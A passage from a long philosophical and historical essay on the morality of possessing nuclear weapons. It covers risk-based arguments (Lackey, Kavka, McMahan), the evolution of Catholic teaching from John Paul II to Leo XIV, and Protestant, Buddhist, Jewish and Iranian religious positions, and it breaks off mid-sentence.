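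Kavka and the political scientist Russell Hardin both published criticisms, which Lackey answered in a short reply, *Disarmament Revisited* (Lackey 1983). Much of the disagreement was about what would happen to a disarmed West. Some people thought a Soviet nuclear attack would be almost certain. If they were right, Lackey's test would favour deterrence as long as the chance of a two-sided war stayed below about 7 per cent. Anthony Kenny had replied to them that nobody knows the probabilities. Lackey thought it better to argue at length that their estimate was false. He was surely right, because if nobody knows the probabilities, nobody can say that disarmament is safer either.

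Lackey also thought that retaliation would be such a grave wrong that deterrence was justified only if it was "nearly certain" to succeed. Kavka replied, much as he did to Kenny, that the acceptable risk of failure must also depend on the gravity of the attack that deterrence prevents.

Another objection to Lackey's calculation is that it counts only lives, whereas many people in the West also feared Soviet domination. McMahan considered both dangers and argued that nuclear war would be much worse than Soviet domination for everyone, including people in the West and Soviet citizens. He argued that it would also be worse for future generations because it might cause human extinction, although he accepted that most scientists thought this unlikely. He concluded that the United States should replace its nuclear deterrent with conventional defences, provided that this did not increase the chance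 of domination by significantly more than it reduced the chance of nuclear war.

Kavka had reached the opposite conclusion using what he called the Disaster Avoidance Principle. It applies when people can rank the possible disasters by severity and likelihood but have no reliable figures for either. He thought it rational in that situation to choose the policy with the best chance of avoiding disaster altogether.

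| Policy | Nuclear war | Soviet domination | Either disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear deterrence | 10% | 2% | 12% |
| Conventional defence only | 2% | 12% | 14% |

On these figures, Kavka would keep the deterrent, because 12 per cent is less than 14. McMahan would give it up, because that cuts the chance of the worse disaster by eight points and raises the chance of the lesser one by only ten. He also pointed out that Kavka's conclusion depends on the chance of Soviet domination being small while the deterrent is in place. If that chance were 6 per cent, deterrence would carry a 16 per cent risk of either disaster, and Kavka's principle would also favour giving up the deterrent. Supporters of the arsenal would have difficulty calling the chance of domination negligible, since they often warned that any small weakness in American forces might let Moscow coerce the West into surrender.

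McMahan's principle is more reasonable when one disaster is far worse than the other. If nuclear war might end civilisation, it seems odd to treat a chance of it as no worse than an equal chance of Soviet rule. But his conclusion depends on disarmament greatly reducing the chance of nuclear war without making Soviet domination much more likely, and he admitted that he could only speculate about how much the risk of domination would rise. Now that the Soviet Union has broken up, the danger an American would weigh against nuclear war is more likely to be the loss of Taiwan or an attack on an ally in Eastern Europe, which is much less frightening than Soviet domination of the world. For somebody living in Taiwan or Estonia, the danger may be just as bad as before.

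In *Nuclear disarmament as a moral certainty* (2010), an essay that dates from the same Cold War debate, Robert Goodin tried to avoid these estimates. He argued that we have no trustworthy probabilities for nuclear war, so we should look for policies that make it impossible rather than merely unlikely. This would be a good reason for all countries to disarm together, if they could be sure that none would rearm. It is a weaker reason for one country to disarm alone, because its rivals could still attack it or fight a nuclear war with each other. We still need the estimates to decide whether disarming alone is better than deterrence.

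### Wronging people who are never harmed

A woman in Lagos might accept that deterrence saves lives on balance and still say that the United States and Russia have no right to risk hers. But it is hard to say what either country has done to her if nuclear war never happens.

Suppose a man puts one bullet in a six-chambered revolver, spins the cylinder, points the gun at a sleeping stranger and pulls the trigger. The chamber is empty, and she sleeps on. Nearly everyone would say that he has wronged her, as the two men wronged the banker's daughter, even though he is not using her to control anybody. So we can wrong people simply by putting them at risk. An essay published by Carnegie Council (2016) suggests that one could call it intrinsically wrong to put innocent people at risk at all, but that cannot be right, because anyone who drives to the dentist does so. If possessing nuclear weapons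 wrongs the woman in Lagos and driving does not wrong the pedestrians along the way, there must be a relevant difference between the two.

Consent alone is not a sufficient explanation, since the pedestrians have not agreed to the risk either. They might agree if asked, because they also need ambulances, buses and deliveries, but then the explanation depends mostly on the benefits they share.

The legal scholar George Fletcher thought it fair to impose a risk on people who impose a similar risk on you. Drivers, for example, endanger one another to about the same degree. Lackey pointed out that countries without nuclear weapons cannot impose a similar risk in return, and that the nuclear powers work hard to keep them from being able to. He calculated in 1985 that the countries practising deterrence had about a third of the world's population. With India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea included,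 the nuclear-armed states now have a little under half, which leaves more than four billion people in countries without nuclear weapons.

A defender could reply that those people benefit as well, since both world wars killed people in countries that had no part in starting them. This is a good reply if deterrence prevents such wars. Lackey denied that the United States could claim credit merely for refraining from a preventive war, and compared such a claim to a driver claiming to have improved road safety by not driving drunk.

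One apparent difference from driving is the size of the risk. Lackey supposed that American drivers killed 20,000 people a year and that a nuclear winter, the cooling that smoke from burning cities might cause, would kill 200 million people outside the United States. At that rate, drivers would take 10,000 years to kill as many. He asked whether anyone could honestly believe that deterrence would last that long without a catastrophe.

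But this compares total deaths, and the right in question belongs to each person separately. About one in 12,000 of the 234 million Americans died on the roads each year. The nuclear winter would kill 200 million of about 4.65 billion people. If such a war had a 0.25 per cent chance of happening each year, each of those people would have about a one in 9,000 chance of dying in it that year, which is close to the risk on the roads. At 0.05 per cent, the chance would be about one in 47,000. So if driving is acceptable because the risk to each person is small, the nuclear risk may be acceptable for the same reason.

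The clearest difference between the two is that the nuclear deaths would come all at once. Lackey described a dictator who lets a hundred prisoners choose between the execution of one of them, chosen by lot, and a 1 per cent chance that he executes them all. Lackey thought that a prisoner who cared only about herself would have little reason to prefer one to the other. But the prisoners might care which they chose because, as McMahan observed, people may be willing to risk their own lives only on the assumption that others will survive. After a car crash, a court can award compensation and the council can redesign the junction, but a large nuclear war might leave neither institution, and perhaps nobody to learn from the mistake.

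The people exposed to the risk have another complaint, which applies even if deterrence is justified overall. Participants in Williams and colleagues' 2024 survey considered six measures, including a secure communications network for leaders and a review by each nuclear-armed state of its safeguards against accidental or mistaken use. The median expert thought that the six together would halve the risk of a catastrophe, but gave the network and the reviews only a 15 per cent chance each of being adopted. We let people drive, but we still require them to keep their brakes working. Similarly, if the experts are right, even a government that is entitled to its weapons may be wronging people by not taking precautions that it could take.

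Citizens of nuclear-armed democracies also risk having their own leaders deliberately commit a massacre on their behalf. McMahan compared people who support a nuclear arsenal to a man with a violent temper who buys a gun. The man has no plan to shoot anybody, but he is risking becoming a killer, and that is a reason not to buy the gun.

### Inherently risky and inherently wrong

If possession is wrong because of the risk, a safe enough arsenal would not be wrong. A government could store its warheads away from its missiles, take its forces off high alert and give its leaders hours to check a warning. At some point the remaining risk might be no worse than other risks that people accept.

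The risk could not easily reach zero, though, because the simplest way for a country to convince an enemy that it might use its weapons is to be willing to use them. Even if its leader secretly intended never to use them, the weapons could be stolen, be involved in an accident or pass to a successor who was willing to use them. The risk is therefore inherent in possession, in the sense that no government can have a working arsenal without it.

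Unlike the danger, the wrongness depends on circumstances. Driving is also inherently dangerous, but we condemn only particular drivers, such as those who are drunk or going too fast. Someone who relies on the argument from risk can condemn the existing arsenals on similar grounds, if the danger is as great as the experts think and the benefits are less than their owners claim. But that judgement could change even if the weapons and their owners' intentions stayed the same. A new treaty and better warning systems might make permissible an arsenal that is wrong today, and a war over Taiwan might have the opposite effect.

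## How the Catholic Church moved from tolerating deterrence to condemning possession

For most of the nuclear age, the Catholic Church also judged deterrence by circumstances. In 1982 Pope John Paul II told the United Nations that deterrence could be morally acceptable for the time being, as a step towards disarmament. This conditional acceptance was the usual Catholic view for about thirty years. In 2017 Pope Francis condemned possession without mentioning any condition. Catholics disagree about whether he changed the teaching or applied it to a world in which governments had stopped disarming.

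### A ban by agreement

Six months after the Cuban missile crisis, John XXIII (1963) published *Pacem in Terris*, an encyclical, which is a formal letter in which a pope teaches the whole Church. "Nuclear weapons must be banned," he wrote, and countries must reduce their stockpiles together, under mutual inspection. He accepted that the weapons deterred, and saw no reason to disbelieve governments that said they had them only for that purpose. But he thought people were right to be afraid, because a war that nobody wanted could begin through "some chance and unforeseen circumstance". He also objected that the arms race used up money that poorer countries needed, and thought lasting peace required mutual trust rather than equal armaments.

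John XXIII did not say what a government should do with its weapons while it waited for the others to agree.

In *Gaudium et Spes* (1965), the Catholic bishops at the Second Vatican Council condemned any act of war "aimed indiscriminately at the destruction of entire cities" as a crime against God and humanity. This included what Anscombe had called murder nine years earlier. The bishops were much more cautious about deterrence. They noted that many people considered it the best available way to keep "peace of a sort", then set the question aside with the words "Whatever be the facts about this method of deterrence". They called the arms race a trap that hurt the poor, and wanted countries to disarm "not unilaterally indeed, but proceeding at an equal pace", so a government that kept its weapons while it negotiated in good faith was doing what the council asked.

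The council's bishops warned that modern weapons give their possessors "a kind of occasion" for committing such atrocities, and that a chain of events can drive people to terrible decisions. In Catholic moral teaching, an occasion of sin is a situation likely to tempt someone into sinning, which people should avoid if they can. This is close to McMahan's comparison with a violent man who buys a gun. The bishops could have concluded that governments should get rid of the weapons at once, but they only begged leaders to think constantly about their responsibility.

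### John Paul II's condition

John Paul II (1982) ended the council's silence on deterrence with his *Message of His Holiness Pope John Paul II to the General Assembly*, written for a special session on disarmament. According to Crisis Magazine's *The Pope, the Press and Nuclear Deterrence*, Cardinal Agostino Casaroli read it in French on 11 June, when the press gallery was almost empty. In the sentence that later Catholic documents kept quoting, John Paul wrote that "in current conditions" deterrence based on balance "may still be judged morally acceptable", provided that governments treated it as a step toward gradual disarmament and not as an end in itself.

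He limited this permission to the conditions of 1982 and to deterrence based on a balance of forces. Earlier in the message, he had warned that governments seeking balance were easily tempted to seek superiority. Deterrence also had to lead toward disarmament. He called it a minimum, always exposed to "the real danger of explosion", and asked for negotiated reductions that were balanced, simultaneous and internationally controlled.

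John Paul II's condition that deterrence be a step toward disarmament is a good answer to the argument from risk, because people can reasonably accept a danger for some years if that is the safest way to end it. It does not answer the argument from intention. Finnis, Boyle and Grisez held that planning to kill civilians is wrong. If they are right, disarmament talks do not excuse it, just as a man who plans to kill his neighbour is not excused by planning to sell the gun next year. John Paul II did not say in his message what a government might intend to do if deterrence failed.

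The U.S. National Conference of Catholic Bishops adopted *The Challenge of Peace* (1983) by 238 votes to 9, according to Christianity Today's *Catholic Bishops Say "No" to Nuclear Arms*. The bishops repeated the pope's sentence and announced a "strictly conditional moral acceptance of deterrence", but added that deterrence must not include the intention to use nuclear weapons indiscriminately or disproportionately. They said Catholics had to be willing "not to intend or to do moral evil even to save our own lives".

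The bishops left very few permissible uses of nuclear weapons. They ruled out attacks on population centres in all circumstances, even in retaliation for an attack on American cities. They could think of no situation that would justify starting a nuclear war, "on however restricted a scale", and asked NATO to move quickly towards a promise never to use the weapons first. They also doubted that anyone could keep a nuclear war limited, and put the burden of proof on people who thought it possible. But they did not condemn every retaliatory strike on a military target. Quinlan's complaint that they tolerated the weapons while forbidding virtually all use of them is therefore fair. The word "virtually" matters because, if they had ruled out the remaining uses too, it is hard to see how they could have avoided asking the United States to disarm unilaterally.

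Some Catholics thought the bishops had gone too far. Crisis Magazine's *The Morality of Deterrence*, a response to a draft of the letter, complained that they had not faced the problems deterrence was meant to solve, and that they risked aggravating both "the moral crisis and the nuclear danger". Another reply, *Moral Clarity in the Nuclear Age Part II*, accepted that Catholics had to try to prevent nuclear war, but held that how to do so was mainly a matter of prudential judgement, a decision about particular circumstances on which people with the same principles may disagree. The bishops conceded much of this. They said that noncombatant immunity was binding on everyone, but that Catholics should take the bishops' rejection of first use seriously without having to accept it, because it applied principles to facts.

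### Whether governments kept the condition

For a time the condition seemed to be met. John Paul II (1988), in his *Message of His Holiness John Paul II to the Third Special Session*, found hope in the two major powers' determination to reach new agreements. The Cold War then ended, and by 2014 the number of warheads had fallen by about three-quarters from its 1986 level.

In 1993 the American bishops restated their criteria, reproduced in USCCB's *Excerpts on Building Cooperative Security*, that a country could use nuclear weapons only to deter nuclear attack, should aim for sufficiency and not superiority, and had to treat deterrence as a step towards disarmament. They reported that some people thought the 1983 judgement still held because governments had made real progress and still needed some weapons against existing nuclear threats. Others wanted to withdraw it because the Soviet threat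 had gone and the nuclear powers seemed unwilling to accept that they must eliminate the weapons. The Berkley Center's *Clear Moral Guidance Toward Nuclear Abolition* explains that five years later, 75 American bishops in the Catholic peace organisation Pax Christi USA withdrew the judgement and condemned American deterrence because the required progress had not happened.

Both groups knew the same warhead numbers but disagreed about what it means for deterrence to be a step towards disarmament. A government might scrap 20,000 surplus warheads and plan to keep the remaining 5,000 forever. That government has easily met the condition if it only requires reductions, but has never met it if the policy must aim at eliminating the weapons.

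Nebel and Reichberg (2015) take the latter view in their editorial for *Nuclear Deterrence*, a collection of Catholic texts with commentary. They argue that the nuclear powers never treated deterrence as temporary and show little willingness to give it up. Gregory Reichberg, a philosopher at the Peace Research Institute Oslo, also asks whether confidence in deterrence has become an obstacle to disarmament. This seems to be a weakness in conditional acceptance itself, which requires a government to work towards abolishing the deterrent it believes is keeping it safe. The better deterrence seems to work, the less reason the government has to give it up. John Paul II had set no deadline and named no one to judge progress, so any government could say that it was still working towards disarmament.

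Vatican diplomats gave their own verdict in a paper for a conference in Vienna in December 2014. *Nuclear Disarmament: Time for Abolition*, which Nebel and Reichberg reprint, recalls the Church's provisional acceptance of possession and continues: "This condition has not been fulfilled — far from it." The diplomats complained that the nuclear powers were modernising their arsenals, and that even after their 2010 treaty, the United States and Russia had many more missiles than Cold War strategists had thought necessary for stable deterrence. *From Deterrence to Abolition; Vatican Revises Stance on Weapons*, published in the magazine *America*, pointed out that negotiations between the two countries had nevertheless led to substantial cuts.

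A good disarmament treaty would have answered that objection, but the diplomats also questioned the distinction between possession and use. They argued that a deterrent is already active before any attack, because it consists of targeting plans, drills, readiness checks, alerts, and even screening to find operators who might refuse to fire. This is the argument from intention, applied to the institution rather than to its leader's private thoughts, so it applies even if the leader is secretly bluffing. Elsewhere they listed accidents and false alarms, which are the basis of the argument from risk.

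The diplomats wrote that one could say "by way of a narrow casuistry" that possessing nuclear weapons was not evil in itself, but that it came very close, because the weapons work only by threatening "death to masses of human beings". They also called for everyone to affirm "the immorality of their possession". These positions are consistent, because in Catholic moral theology an act is evil in itself only if it is wrong in every possible circumstance, and possession could be wrong in all the circumstances that exist today without meeting that standard. Still, the diplomats conceded this grudgingly, and their reason for saying "very close" would apply to any deterrent that relied on threatening mass death, including one that was part of a successful disarmament process.

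### The sentence of November 2017

Three years later, Francis himself condemned possession at a Vatican symposium. In his *Address of His Holiness Pope Francis to Participants in the International Symposium*, Francis (2017) expressed concern about the catastrophic effects of any use of nuclear weapons on people and the environment, then added that "if we also take into account the risk of an accidental detonation", the threat to use them, "as well as their very possession, is to be firmly condemned". He explained that the weapons "exist in the service of a mentality of fear" that affects all of humanity.

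Francis condemned both the threat to use nuclear weapons and their possession, but his reasons do not support both equally well. The risk of an accident is a reason not to have the weapons, but it has little to do with whether threatening someone with them is wrong, since a government that threatens nobody can still drop a bomb by mistake. The usual objections to a threat are that the government means to carry it out or that it is using people as hostages, and Francis mentioned neither. Fear supports both condemnations better, because a deterrent needs both the weapons and a threat, spoken or unspoken, to frighten anyone.

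Some readers take Francis to have declared possession wrong in itself. He wrote "very possession", gave no time limit, and did not mention John Paul II's condition. His point about fear also seems to apply to every nuclear deterrent, no matter how safe its weapons are or how well disarmament talks are going. If he only meant that governments had broken a condition, he could have said so, as his diplomats had in 2014.

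He may instead have judged that the old condition had failed. Earlier in the speech he had said that the arms race "continues unabated", and the words "if we also take into account" introduce a fact about the world that could change. Nothing suggests that he thought John Paul II had been mistaken in 1982. Christiansen (2017), in *Will Vatican conference nuclear arms bring diplomatic breakthrough*, noted that the Vatican had already been critical of deterrence for several years. The Holy See Mission to the United Nations, in its own history, stresses that the Church has "consistently rejected deterrence" as a reliable or permanent basis for peace. That is true, but it leaves out the change since John Paul II, who rejected deterrence as a permanent basis for peace but accepted it in the meantime.

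The two interpretations would lead to different conclusions if Russia, the United States and China agreed to eliminate their arsenals over twenty years. In the fifth year, each would still have hundreds or thousands of warheads and might rely on them to deter the others from cheating. If Francis meant that the old condition had failed, such a treaty could make possession tolerable again. If he meant that possession is wrong in itself, each country would be doing wrong as long as it relied on its warheads for deterrence, though not merely because it was still dismantling them.

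The documents as a whole support the interpretation that the Church condemned possession because its condition for tolerating deterrence had failed, mainly because the Holy See explained its change of mind that way in 2014 and never withdrew the explanation. Even so, Francis's sentence is hard to read as permitting anyone to possess nuclear weapons. The interpretations lead to the same verdict at present, because usable stockpiles are growing again and New START has no successor, so the condition fails whether one judges by the number of weapons or by the direction of change.

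### Nagasaki, Hiroshima and the flight home

Francis spoke in Hiroshima and Nagasaki on 24 November 2019. At Nagasaki, in his *Address of the Holy Father on Nuclear Weapons* (2019), he argued mostly that the weapons do not work. People long for security, he said, and possessing weapons of mass destruction "is not the answer to this desire". He thought they gave a false sense of security, poisoned relations between peoples and used up money that could have helped children living in inhumane conditions. He also promised the Church's support for the treaty banning them. A defender of deterrence who thinks the weapons prevented a third world war would dispute most of this on factual grounds.

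At Hiroshima that evening he was much blunter. He called the use of atomic energy for war immoral and then said the same of possessing nuclear weapons, adding that he had said so two years before. This is the strongest evidence that he meant to condemn possession in itself, because he condemned it alongside use and without qualification. But on the flight back to Rome he argued from risk again. He told reporters that the Catechism, the Church's official summary of its teaching, should condemn possession as well as use, because an accident or the madness of one leader could destroy humanity. "Immoral" can mean wrong in every circumstance or wrong in present circumstances, and his reasons fit the second meaning better.

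### How much authority these statements have

None of these documents is presented as infallible, and they differ in rank. A constitution approved by the world's bishops together with the pope, such as *Gaudium et Spes*, carries more weight than an encyclical, and an encyclical carries more than a speech to a conference. The Second Vatican Council taught that Catholics should respect a pope's ordinary teaching, and should judge how firmly he means it from the kind of document, how often he repeats the point and how he expresses it. By that test, Francis's condemnation of possession is stronger than a single speech would suggest, since he repeated it emphatically. But he had not added it to the Catechism when he died in April 2025, although he had changed the Catechism's paragraph on the death penalty in 2018. The passage reproduced in the USCCB's *Excerpts from* the Catechism repeats the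 council's condemnation of destroying whole cities.

Catholic critics can therefore accept every moral principle in these documents and still defend an arsenal. A pope has no special knowledge of how likely an accident is, or of whether Russia would have attacked a disarmed Western Europe. This old reply about prudential judgement has some force against a condemnation that relies on risk, but much less against the rule that nobody may intend to destroy a city. The American bishops presented that rule as a universal moral principle, and a government with better warning systems would still be breaking it.

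Catholics who serve in nuclear forces are in an uncomfortable position. The American bishops quoted the council's view that soldiers who do their duty properly contribute to peace, but they also wanted the law to protect conscientious objectors. The Catechism adds that blind obedience is no excuse and that people must resist orders to commit genocide. A Catholic officer on a missile submarine must therefore refuse an order to destroy a city. In 2017 and at Nagasaki, Francis did not tell such officers to resign before receiving such an order.

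Catholic moral theologians distinguish formal cooperation in a wrong, where the helper shares the wrongdoer's intention, from material cooperation, where the helper contributes without sharing it. Formal cooperation is always wrong, but material cooperation may be excusable if the contribution is remote and the reason good enough. The cook on a nuclear submarine could probably plead material cooperation. An officer who is ready to launch at whatever target she is given would find that much harder. If she privately resolved to refuse any order to attack a city, she would not share the intention. But the navy relies on her not having made that resolution, and the Vatican diplomats of 2014 mentioned that nuclear states screen their operators to exclude people who have. She would have to hide her resolution to keep her job, and Quinlan thought no armed force could sustain that kind of double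 life.

### Leo XIV and the claim that deterrence is indispensable

Leo XIV, who became pope in May 2025, has continued in the same direction. In his message for the World Day of Peace on 1 January 2026, he described nuclear deterrence as an expression of irrational relations between nations, based on fear and force instead of law, justice and trust. He also quoted John XXIII's 1963 remark about people living in constant fear.

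Leo returned to the subject in his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, presented on 25 May 2026. It is mainly about artificial intelligence, but a sentence about war in paragraph 192 drew what America (2026) called "inordinate attention". Leo wrote that just war theory had "all too often been used to justify any kind of war" and was now outdated, though he preserved the right to self-defence "in the strictest sense". Word on Fire's *'Magnifica Humanitas' and the Just War Theory* found this ironic, since the theory goes back to St Augustine and Leo belongs to the Augustinian order. The National Catholic Register's *Can Wars Still Be Just?* took the milder view that he wanted the theory re-examined.

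Calling just war theory outdated might seem to undermine the Church's own case against nuclear weapons. The American bishops had condemned attacks on cities by applying the theory's rules of discrimination and proportionality, and a defender of the arsenal could ask why those rules should still apply to nuclear weapons.

But just war theory has two parts, one about when a country may go to war and one about what it may do while fighting. Leo complained that governments had used the theory to justify too many wars. That complaint concerns the decision to fight, and it does not imply that civilians have become legitimate targets. Noncombatant immunity also does not depend on the rest of the theory, because Anscombe's principle about killing the innocent would hold even if no war were just. The change is also smaller than the headlines suggested because John XXIII had already written that in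 the atomic age it "no longer makes sense" to treat war as a way of repairing injustice.

Crux's *Leo in new AI text condemns culture of power that fuels war* (2026) reports Leo's argument that fear of weapons able to destroy humanity once encouraged negotiation and restraint, but that arsenals have now grown and their use seems "less improbable". Usable stockpiles have grown, though the world total has not. Leo regretted that the treaty banning nuclear weapons might remain "largely symbolic" because the major nuclear powers had not joined it. In paragraph 194 he called the idea that nuclear deterrence is indispensable a "widespread yet erroneous belief".

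This puts the criticism of deterrence in a more authoritative kind of document than Francis's speeches. But calling the belief erroneous is different from calling possession immoral. A government could have weapons it does not need without wronging anyone by that fact alone. Conversely, Finnis, Boyle and Grisez thought the West had to give up its deterrent even though they expected terrible consequences.

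Leo's claim challenges the most common excuse for possession, that there is no other way to be safe. If Leo is right, John Paul II's conditional acceptance of deterrence in 1982 has lost much of its basis, because he was tolerating a dangerous minimum when nothing better seemed possible. But whether deterrence is necessary is partly a question of strategy, and a pope can be wrong about that. A Catholic in Estonia who believes that only American nuclear weapons keep the Russian army out disagrees with Leo about strategy, but may agree with him entirely about the morality of killing civilians.

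## Condemnations of nuclear weapons in other religious traditions

Few other religions have a leader who can speak for all their members, as the pope does for Catholics. Their condemnations come from assemblies, bishops and individual teachers, who disagree about what is wrong and why. Nearly all of them condemn nuclear war. Fewer condemn possessing nuclear weapons without ever firing them, and some religious leaders have defended it.

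### From atomic war to the weapons themselves

In 1948 the first assembly of the World Council of Churches, a fellowship of mainly Protestant, Anglican and Orthodox churches, declared that fighting a war with atomic bombs or other modern weapons was "a sin against God and a degradation of man". In Vancouver in 1983, the council declared that producing and deploying nuclear weapons, as well as using them, was "a crime against humanity". Spencer (1983) reported in *Churches protest arms race* that fewer than five of the 835 delegates opposed the statement.

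The famous sentence does not mention possession. A warhead in storage is not deployed, and its owner may have made it decades ago. The delegates are very unlikely to have meant to excuse storage, but their wording avoids condemning a state for holding warheads while it dismantles them.

Lawyers normally use "crime against humanity" for widespread or systematic attacks on civilians. Anyone who applies the term to a factory or a missile base is assuming that making the weapons shares in the wrong of using them, and the sentence gives no reason for this. The United Church of Canada's *Confessing Our Faith in a Nuclear Age* (1984) made the same claim in nearly the same words. The Church of the Brethren, an American peace church, gave a reason in 1997, which was the argument from risk. In a passage quoted in Sojourners' *Crime Against Humanity*, it argued that developing ever more destructive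 weapons "can only make their eventual use more likely".

The American Episcopal bishops also argued from risk in 1981, calling "massive nuclear overkill poised for instant use" a deadly insecurity for the whole world (quoted by a commission of the Episcopal Church, 1982). But this objection concerns the size and readiness of the arsenals, so it might not apply to a small force kept off alert.

Some countries have no nuclear weapons but rely on an ally's. In *Central Committee calls on churches to work towards a nuclear free world*, the World Council of Churches asked member churches to examine what they were bearing witness to by "accepting protection from nuclear weapons". If deterrence uses civilians as hostages, these countries benefit from the hostage-taking too.

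### Creation and idolatry

*In defense of creation* (1986), a pastoral letter and 30,000-word study from the United Methodist Council of Bishops in the United States, was the fullest Protestant attack on deterrence. The bishops gave a "clear and unconditioned no" to any use of nuclear weapons, according to Sojourners' *Evangelists Of Shalom*, and refused to bless deterrence even as a "temporary warrant". The American Catholic bishops had accepted deterrence on strict conditions three years earlier.

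One of the bishops' reasons for the refusal depended on circumstances, though the refusal itself sounds absolute. They wrote that unrelenting escalation had undermined the moral case for deterrence, "even as an interim ethic" (Los Angeles Times, 1986). Vatican diplomats made much the same complaint in 2014. The bishops' reason would not have applied if the superpowers had been disarming in 1986, and in December 1987 they agreed to scrap a whole class of missiles.

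The United Methodist bishops add a concern for creation to the three arguments. They wrote "under the darkening shadows of a threatening nuclear winter", a phrase quoted in the Political Theology Network's *On the 25th Anniversary of the United Methodist Bishops’*. For people who believe that the earth belongs to God, a war that ruined it would wrong God as well as the dead. This is a reason against using the weapons, and it counts against possessing them only if possession makes such a war likely enough. It therefore strengthens the argument from risk but does not replace it.

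The bishops also called adherence to deterrence "idolatry", according to a hostile article in FrontPage Magazine. Idolatry, in the biblical sense, means placing the trust owed to God in something people have made. A nation could commit it even if its arsenal were perfectly safe and it held no one hostage and had no plan to fire. The fault would then lie in the nation's attitude to its weapons. A government that regards its missiles as a dangerous stopgap is not worshipping them, and a nation can put the same faith in its tanks or its money. The charge also gives unbelievers no reason to object to nuclear weapons, whereas the rule against killing civilians does.

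Twelve of the roughly 75 Methodists in Congress complained that an early draft of the bishops' letter had not taken the Soviet threat seriously enough. Two theologians instead attacked the bishops' claim that the church must go beyond both pacifism and just war reasoning. The pacifist Stanley Hauerwas objected vigorously, as the Ethics and Public Policy Center's *The Hauerwas Theses* recounts. Paul Ramsey, who wanted a deterrent aimed only at military targets, replied with a book, *Speak Up for Just War or Pacifism*. They had a point, because pacifists object to nuclear weapons for the same reason they object to rifles, while just war thinkers have to show what makes nuclear weapons different.

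The Methodist bishops refused to bless nuclear deterrence, but their practical demands were milder. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Methodist Bishops’ Letter on Peace Will Be Read at Services on Sunday*, they wanted a multilateral and verifiable freeze on making and deploying nuclear weapons, which would have left both superpowers with their existing deterrents.

### The Church of England keeps the deterrent

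*The Church and the Bomb* (1982), a report commissioned by the Church of England's Board for Social Responsibility, concluded that just war principles ruled out using nuclear weapons and recommended that Britain give up its own. According to the Church Times, this call for unilateral disarmament reportedly "angered and disturbed" Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher.

In February 1983 the General Synod, the Church of England's governing body, overwhelmingly rejected the proposal for unilateral nuclear disarmament. Robert Runcie, the Archbishop of Canterbury, had warned that it would undermine current peace talks and have a "traumatic effect" on NATO, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Church of England rejects unilateral A-disarmament* (1983). The Archbishop of York told members that they were debating the end of the world and "how we may best delay it". Time's headline, *General Synod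 gives cautious approval to nuclear deterrence*, fairly summarizes the result.

Both archbishops argued from consequences, which would not persuade anyone who thinks planning a massacre is always wrong. The Synod agreed that using nuclear weapons first, even on a small scale, could never be morally justified. It did not rule out retaliation, so a government that would fire only at military targets, and only after a nuclear attack, could have kept its arsenal without defying the Synod.

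The Church of England opposed replacing Britain's Trident missile system in 2007, according to Christian CND, a campaign group. In July 2018 its General Synod debated the new treaty banning nuclear weapons. Bishop Cottrell (2018), who introduced the motion, appealed to just war theory as a way of limiting war. Members passed the motion by 260 votes to 26, with 21 abstentions, according to Christian Today's *Why the CofE's General Synod made the right call on nuclear arms*.

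The Joint Public Issues Team, which works for several other British churches, welcomed the Church of England as a fellow supporter of the treaty, but this overstated the Church's support. The motion, as printed in the Church Times, asks the government to respond to the treaty by restating its existing duty to pursue disarmament and explaining how it will do so. *General Synod debate* (Pocklington, 2018) reports that members rejected an amendment asking Britain to sign. Eight months after Pope Francis had condemned possession, the Church of England was still close to conditional acceptance. Its report for the debate, *The Ethics of Nuclear Weapons* (2018), observed that Christians had taken both sides in good faith and that the ethical arguments had not changed.

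### Josei Toda's death sentence

On 8 September 1957 Josei Toda, the second president of the Japanese Buddhist movement Soka Gakkai, spoke to 50,000 of its young members in a stadium in Yokohama. Toda (1957) proposed the death penalty for anyone responsible for using nuclear weapons, "even if that person is on the winning side". He reasoned that the citizens of the world have "an inviolable right to live", and that anyone who jeopardises this right is a devil.

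Toda proposed a penalty for using nuclear weapons, but his reason, that no one may jeopardise the right to live, can also apply to possessing them. If possession endangers everyone's life, as the argument from risk holds, his principle condemns it. But drivers endanger lives too, so the principle needs a limit, and Toda did not offer one.

Execution is a strange thing for a Buddhist to propose, because the first Buddhist precept is not to kill. Arai, in *Confronting the desire to arm*, interprets the death sentence as aimed at the destructive side of human nature, not at particular people. This reading is hard to reconcile with Toda's words, which refer to people, and even to conquerors, but it fits how his successors interpreted them. Soka Gakkai International's *Nuclear Abolition* traces the movement's disarmament work to the speech and describes the weapons as embodying "the bleakest aspects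 of the human heart". Anscombe similarly thought the weapons were a symptom of what their owners were prepared to do.

In *Toda's call for nuclear abolition*, the movement goes further and attributes to Toda the view that nuclear weapons embody "absolute evil". Taken literally, this view would make possessing them wrong, whatever the owner planned to do with them.

### Self-defence in Jewish law

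The Talmud teaches that if someone is coming to kill you, you should get up early and kill him first. In 1962 Immanuel Jakobovits, who later became Britain's chief rabbi, argued that this permits killing only to save the defender's own life. He concluded that a defensive war likely to destroy both sides could never be justified, because it would not save the defender. If the only choices really were mutual destruction and surrender, he thought a country should surrender.

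Jakobovits's reasoning differs from Anscombe's because it does not depend on the innocence of the people killed. It is closer to Kavka's observation that retaliation after a nuclear attack would save nobody, and both concern what to do once deterrence has failed. A government could agree with Jakobovits about what to do then and still keep the weapons in the hope that deterrence never fails. To condemn such a government, one would have to add the Wrongful Intentions Principle or show that the danger of deterrence failing is too great. Judaism has no central authority, so other rabbis need not accept his limit on self-defence.

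### Khamenei's fatwa

Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader from 1989 until American and Israeli strikes killed him on 28 February 2026, had the power to turn a religious condemnation directly into state policy. According to *Could Iran legalize nuclear bombs?* (Goldberg, 2026), Iranian diplomats told the International Atomic Energy Agency in August 2005 that he had issued a fatwa, or religious ruling, forbidding the production, stockpiling and use of nuclear weapons. Stockpiling is possession, so this version went further than the Vancouver statement.

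It is uncertain whether Ali Khamenei ever forbade more than the use of nuclear weapons. Shapoo (2026), in *With Ali Khamenei gone, who will restrain Iran from pursuing nuclear weapons?*, dates an oral fatwa to October 2003, but notes that critics recognise only the closing paragraph of a 2010 message to a disarmament conference. At times Khamenei seemed to forbid only use. Isfahani (2026), in *Iran's ayatollah pushes the nuclear limits*, argues that he never banned more than that, and that Tehran falsely presented his words as a ban on the bomb. But Khamenei's own website, as quoted in The National's *Did Ali Khamenei's 'nuclear fatwa' die with him?* (2026), summarised his view that "building and using" the weapons is a sin.

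Iranian jurists have offered several grounds for a ban, which Al Jazeera's *الفتوى النووية.. هل يخرج مجتبى من عباءة أبيه الذي حرّم؟* sets out:

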